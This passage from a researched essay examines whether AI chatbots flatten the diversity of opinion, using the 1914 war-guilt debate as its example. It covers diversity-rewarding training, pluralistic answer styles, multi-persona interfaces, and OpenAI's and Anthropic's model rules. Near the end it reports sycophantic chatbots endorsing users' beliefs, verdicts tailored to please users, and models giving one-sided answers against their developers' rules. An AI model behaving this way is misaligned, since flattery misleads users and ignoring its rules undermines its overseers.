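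Some uniformity may also help people to have new ideas. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) argues that AI makes knowledge within each field more uniform, which makes it easier to combine with knowledge from other fields. A historian who could quickly get a standard account of game theory might use it to reinterpret the crisis of July 1914. According to the paper, this benefit depends on how people engage with the technology. Someone who asks only for a summary of the causes of the war will get a standard account without any new idea.

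#### Reasons to doubt that it will

Past resistance may be a poor guide, because earlier technologies did not generate so much of the culture. Fortune's *Visual elevator music* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems repeatedly described an image and generated a new one from the description. The results converged on bland stock images without any retraining. People rarely use AI in this way, and the article treats the experiment as a test of what happens when nobody intervenes. It therefore provides little evidence about a culture in which people constantly intervene.

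*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) calls AI's effect on cultural diversity an open question but notes that the feedback between models and the text they learn from could preserve today's norms. In that case, the greater danger is that new positions fail to gain a following, rather than that old ones vanish. West Germans using a model trained on text from 1960 would probably have read that the great powers shared the blame for the First World War. Fischer could still have read the files in the archives, but the public might have been less receptive to his book.

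*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) warns that a loss of variety could stall cumulative cultural evolution, in which each generation improves on what it inherits. Its title suggests one possible protection, since groups that keep their variety may outcompete those that don't. This could work for technology, where a group that stops inventing falls behind, but it is harder to see how a country would fall behind because its citizens all agreed about free will.

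Nobody yet knows how long any of these changes would last. Sourati and colleagues note that researchers lack long-term studies of how relying on models affects people's thinking, including whether the effects are reversible. Positions with a large written record, such as Aristotle's ethics or the case against Germany in 1914, are the most likely to recover. Views that people have mostly passed on in conversation, such as a town's own account of a strike, are more vulnerable. If a generation learns the standard version instead, there may be no book or archive from which to revive the old one.

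## Can models be built or used so that disagreement survives?

Developers and users can both make a model's answers more varied, but almost nobody has tested whether this keeps people's opinions varied too. Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, reviewed research on AI systems meant to reflect a range of values. They found that most of it relies on automated scores or expert ratings, not on users' experiences.

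### Training that rewards variety

Suppose a model writes ten equally good essays on who caused the First World War, nine blaming Germany and one blaming Russia. Training that rewards only quality gives the essay blaming Russia no advantage. If the reward also depends on how much each essay differs from the other nine, that essay scores highest, and the model becomes more likely to write others like it.

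*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces DARLING, a training method that rewards quality and variety together. Its developers trained models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 10,000 requests from the WildChat collection of ChatGPT conversations. DARLING beat standard reinforcement learning on two tests of quality and on measures of variety in both meaning and wording, and it kept this advantage at different temperatures.

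These results measure only model output, and few WildChat requests are about contested questions. A model could also earn the reward for variety by finding new arguments for the same position, such as that Germany was guilty. The reward for quality may even discourage rare positions, since the reward models Kim and colleagues tested favoured the common argument in most debates.

Another approach partly reverses post-training. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) describes a method that returns some of a finished model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, to their pre-trained state. In all three model families tested, this produced more varied answers to open-ended questions than the comparison methods did, and few of the answers were wrong. Counting wrong answers is a useful check when a question has many correct answers, but it cannot be done for contested questions such as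 whether morality is objective.

More variety is not always better. A Chinese newspaper article (Liu 2026, *AI与人*) describes work by researchers at Meta and MIT in which a model first identifies the type of task and then chooses a prompt for it. For an algebra problem, the prompt asks for several methods. A similar step could separate contested questions from settled ones, but the model would then decide which questions informed people disagree about.

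### Asking for several answers

Someone who asks a chatbot the same question in five separate conversations may get the same answer five times. If they ask for five different answers at once, the model can avoid repetition more easily because the earlier answers are in its context. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared separate requests with two alternatives, listing every answer in one pass and adding them one at a time. Both alternatives produced more varied answers of similar quality. However, the paper measured variety in vocabulary and in the steps of a computation, which are very different from opinions.

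*Gacha Decoding* (2026) reproduces a version of a technique called verbalized sampling, in which the prompt tells the model to write a set number of responses, sample them from the full range of possible ones, and estimate how probable each is. Software can then pick one response at random, weighted by those estimates, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, so a less typical answer sometimes reaches the user.

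Most of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list, and the probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares prompts by coverage, the share of a simple question's possible answers that a model gives. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, a plain request for all possible answers achieved 93% coverage, and a request that also asked for probabilities achieved 87%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

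The probabilities could also mislead readers on contested questions. If a chatbot writes 0.6 next to "Germany was to blame", the number is its estimate of how likely that response is. Readers could easily take it for the chance that Germany was to blame, or the share of historians who think so.

*Gacha Decoding* also describes a method that separates the choice of argument from the writing. The model first drafts a plan for an essay, for example on Russia's mobilisation, at a temperature of 1.2, and then writes the essay at its usual temperature. The extra randomness affects what the essay argues without making its sentences incoherent. But the plans still come from the same model, so they will rarely include an argument to which it gives a very low probability.

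Every prompt of this kind has the same limit. Kim and colleagues' models still missed many human arguments even when they wrote more varied essays. Searching the web might supply some of these arguments, although *DIVERGE* (2026) reports that simply combining these prompts with retrieval works poorly. Prompts also help only people who think of using them, and those people probably already suspect that there is more than one answer.

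### Three answers to one question

A developer who wants a model to respect disagreement can have it set out all the reasonable positions, adopt a particular user's outlook, or vary its answers in proportion to the views of a population. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* calls these Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. The table shows how a chatbot might answer someone who asks who was to blame for the First World War.

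| Style | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| All reasonable positions | Historians disagree. Many hold Germany and Austria-Hungary responsible, because Germany promised its ally unconditional support against Serbia. Some put much of the blame on Russia, which mobilised first. Others divide it among six states, and a few chiefly blame Serbia. |
| The user's outlook | To a user who thinks Germany has been treated unfairly: Russia's decision to mobilise turned a regional crisis into a European war. To a user who blames Germany: Germany could have stopped the war in July 1914 and chose not to. |
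| In proportion to a population | To one user: Austria-Hungary and Germany were responsible. To another who asks exactly the same thing: six states share the blame. |

If the model answered in proportion to the views of the BBC's ten historians, four users in ten would read that Austria-Hungary and Germany were jointly responsible, and one in ten would read that Serbia deserved the largest share of the blame.

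Ghosh and colleagues describe a system called modular pluralism that can produce all three styles. A large model draws on several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. It then summarises their outputs, selects the most relevant model, or combines their probabilities.

#### What each style does to opinion

The styles can be compared using the earlier example, in which two equally large camps rate German responsibility at 3 and 7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. Assume that everyone moves halfway towards the verdict they read (w = 0.5). The steered model gives each person their own camp's average view, while the proportional model gives each person an answer drawn at random from the whole population.

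| What people read | Gap between camps | Variance within each camp | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| A list, taken as a verdict of 5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| A list, taken only as information | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| An answer steered to their camp | 4 | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| An answer in proportion to the population | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Steering entrenches groups by making people in each camp agree much more with one another, while the camps stay as far apart as before. Total variance falls only slightly, so steering would look successful by that measure even though nobody had read an argument from the other side.

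Proportional answers preserve the most spread when people believe whatever they read. If everyone adopted the model's answer outright (w = 1), a single fixed answer would eliminate disagreement, while proportional answers would leave the total variance at 5. But each person's belief would then depend on chance, and each user would see only one position, with no sign that other users had read different ones.

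The developer would also have to choose whose opinions the model should reflect. Opinion about 1914 is probably divided differently among historians than among the general public, and it also differs between countries. A model that answered British users in proportion to British opinion and French users in proportion to French opinion would be steering its answers by nationality.

Whether a list preserves the spread of opinion or entrenches groups depends on how readers take it, as the table's two rows for lists show. No experiment has compared the three styles by surveying people before and after they read answers in each style. The nearest evidence is the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, in which the range of opinion did not narrow, but that experiment did not control the style of the chatbots' answers.

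### Several voices on one screen

Ghosh and colleagues propose changing the interface instead of the answer. A multi-persona interface shows replies from several characters side by side, usually all produced by the same model. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher, and lets users change how many characters appear and how much they differ. They suggest that users who see no finished answer will have to compare and weigh the replies. They base the number of characters on role-playing games, which typically give players three to five active characters to follow.

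Those four characters would not help much with a question about 1914, because being an optimist is not a position on who started the war. Characters based on real schools of thought would be more useful, such as one who follows Fritz Fischer and one who stresses Russia's mobilisation. But a single model would play them all, and when models imitated philosophers, they turned specialists into stereotypes. Ghosh and colleagues also cite evidence that a model can drift noticeably from an assigned persona within about eight exchanges.

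Ghosh and colleagues call for studies of how people respond to the proposed design. In one study they summarise, Song and colleagues had people discuss subjects such as self-driving cars and violent video games with AI agents. Several agents shifted people's opinions more than one did, especially among younger and less educated people. Ghosh and colleagues take this as a sign that several voices can broaden what people encounter, but they warn that a group of similar voices could increase the pressure to conform.

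The warning seems better supported than the hope. An interface with several voices would preserve disagreement only if the voices disagreed, and a larger shift in opinion could mean less variety. For example, if one voice moved people a fifth of the way towards its position, the variance in their opinions would fall to 64% of its original value, whereas if several agreeing voices moved them three-tenths of the way, it would fall to 49%.

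Other designs use a single AI voice but ask more of the user. In a system by Ye and colleagues, people must commit to a position before the AI shows them counterarguments, so they can't just adopt the first answer they see. In a study of 94 university students, Xi and colleagues tested a chatbot that asks probing questions. The students got higher marks for their research projects and scored higher on reflective thinking. This is evidence about people and not only about output, but the study didn't measure whether the students kept thinking differently from one another.

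### The laboratories' rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI asked its models to respond to moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, by presenting laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance by default. On subjects with several significant views, the models were to give the strongest arguments for each view and allocate attention according to how widely people accept it and how good the evidence for it is. OpenAI ruled out false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, and wanted its models to condemn slavery and genocide plainly. Users could ask for a different viewpoint.

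OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model can take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and it should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

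Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. According to a passage he quotes from the new version, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The model may raise information or consequences that the user has overlooked, but the user makes the decision. On a contested question such as who caused the First World War, a chatbot could therefore mention Russia's mobilisation to someone who blames Germany alone, as long as it left the conclusion to them.

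*Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers Anthropic's general-access models, though some specialised models do not fully fit it. In it, Anthropic says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, and that Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of perspectives and "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions" (quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*).

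Both companies' defaults are closest to the list of positions. OpenAI's 2025 rules also let users steer the model, and neither company asks for answers in proportion to how common they are in a population. The 2025 Spec came close in one example, where a user insists that the model pick a side and it flips an imaginary coin. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it", but a balanced summary that draws millions of readers towards the middle would shape opinion without breaking any of these rules.

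Whether a model is allowed to take a side may matter more. If it has a consistent default view, everyone who asks for its opinion gets the same answer, and the people who ask are probably the most willing to adopt it.

Models also do not always follow their developers' rules. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Claude often gave one-sided answers in the *Washington Post* test, despite Anthropic's preference for balance.

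### Misleading lists, flattery and impatient readers

A list can make a fringe view look as respectable as a common one. OpenAI's 2025 rule on allocating attention partly solves this, but it doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. Popov's claim to have invented the radio is widely accepted in Russia and much less so elsewhere, so a proportional answer could present him as the main inventor or barely mention him. A model could instead state who holds each view, for example that one of the ten historians the BBC asked gave Serbia the largest share of the blame for the First World War. Readers could then see how little support the view had and how small the sample was.

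Companies that tailor models to individual users have a commercial incentive to flatter them, because people like flattery. Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic chatbots endorsed users' beliefs almost 50% more often than other people did, and users trusted and preferred these chatbots. A company that adjusts its model to what users enjoy could therefore steer those users without deciding to.

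The new Model Spec also includes guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a user wants. Using them to give short answers to someone who prefers them is harmless, but adjusting a verdict to match a user's earlier statement that they blame Russia is sycophancy. Under one possible rule, a model could adapt its examples and level of detail to the user, but should argue for one side only on request and label the result as one-sided. It would also need to correct false claims.

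Many people simply want an answer. A pupil with an essay due tomorrow may not want to read through a debate between four characters, and most users will probably never turn on an optional several-voice mode. A short answer can still leave room for disagreement by giving a verdict, the strongest rival view and the evidence that divides them, which would take three sentences for the 1914 question.

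Hurried readers may take in only the first of those sentences. If a chatbot always began with Germany, everyone would get the same first impression, however fair the rest of the answer was. Developers could vary the order of the positions between users with little effort, and test the effect by asking readers afterwards what they think.
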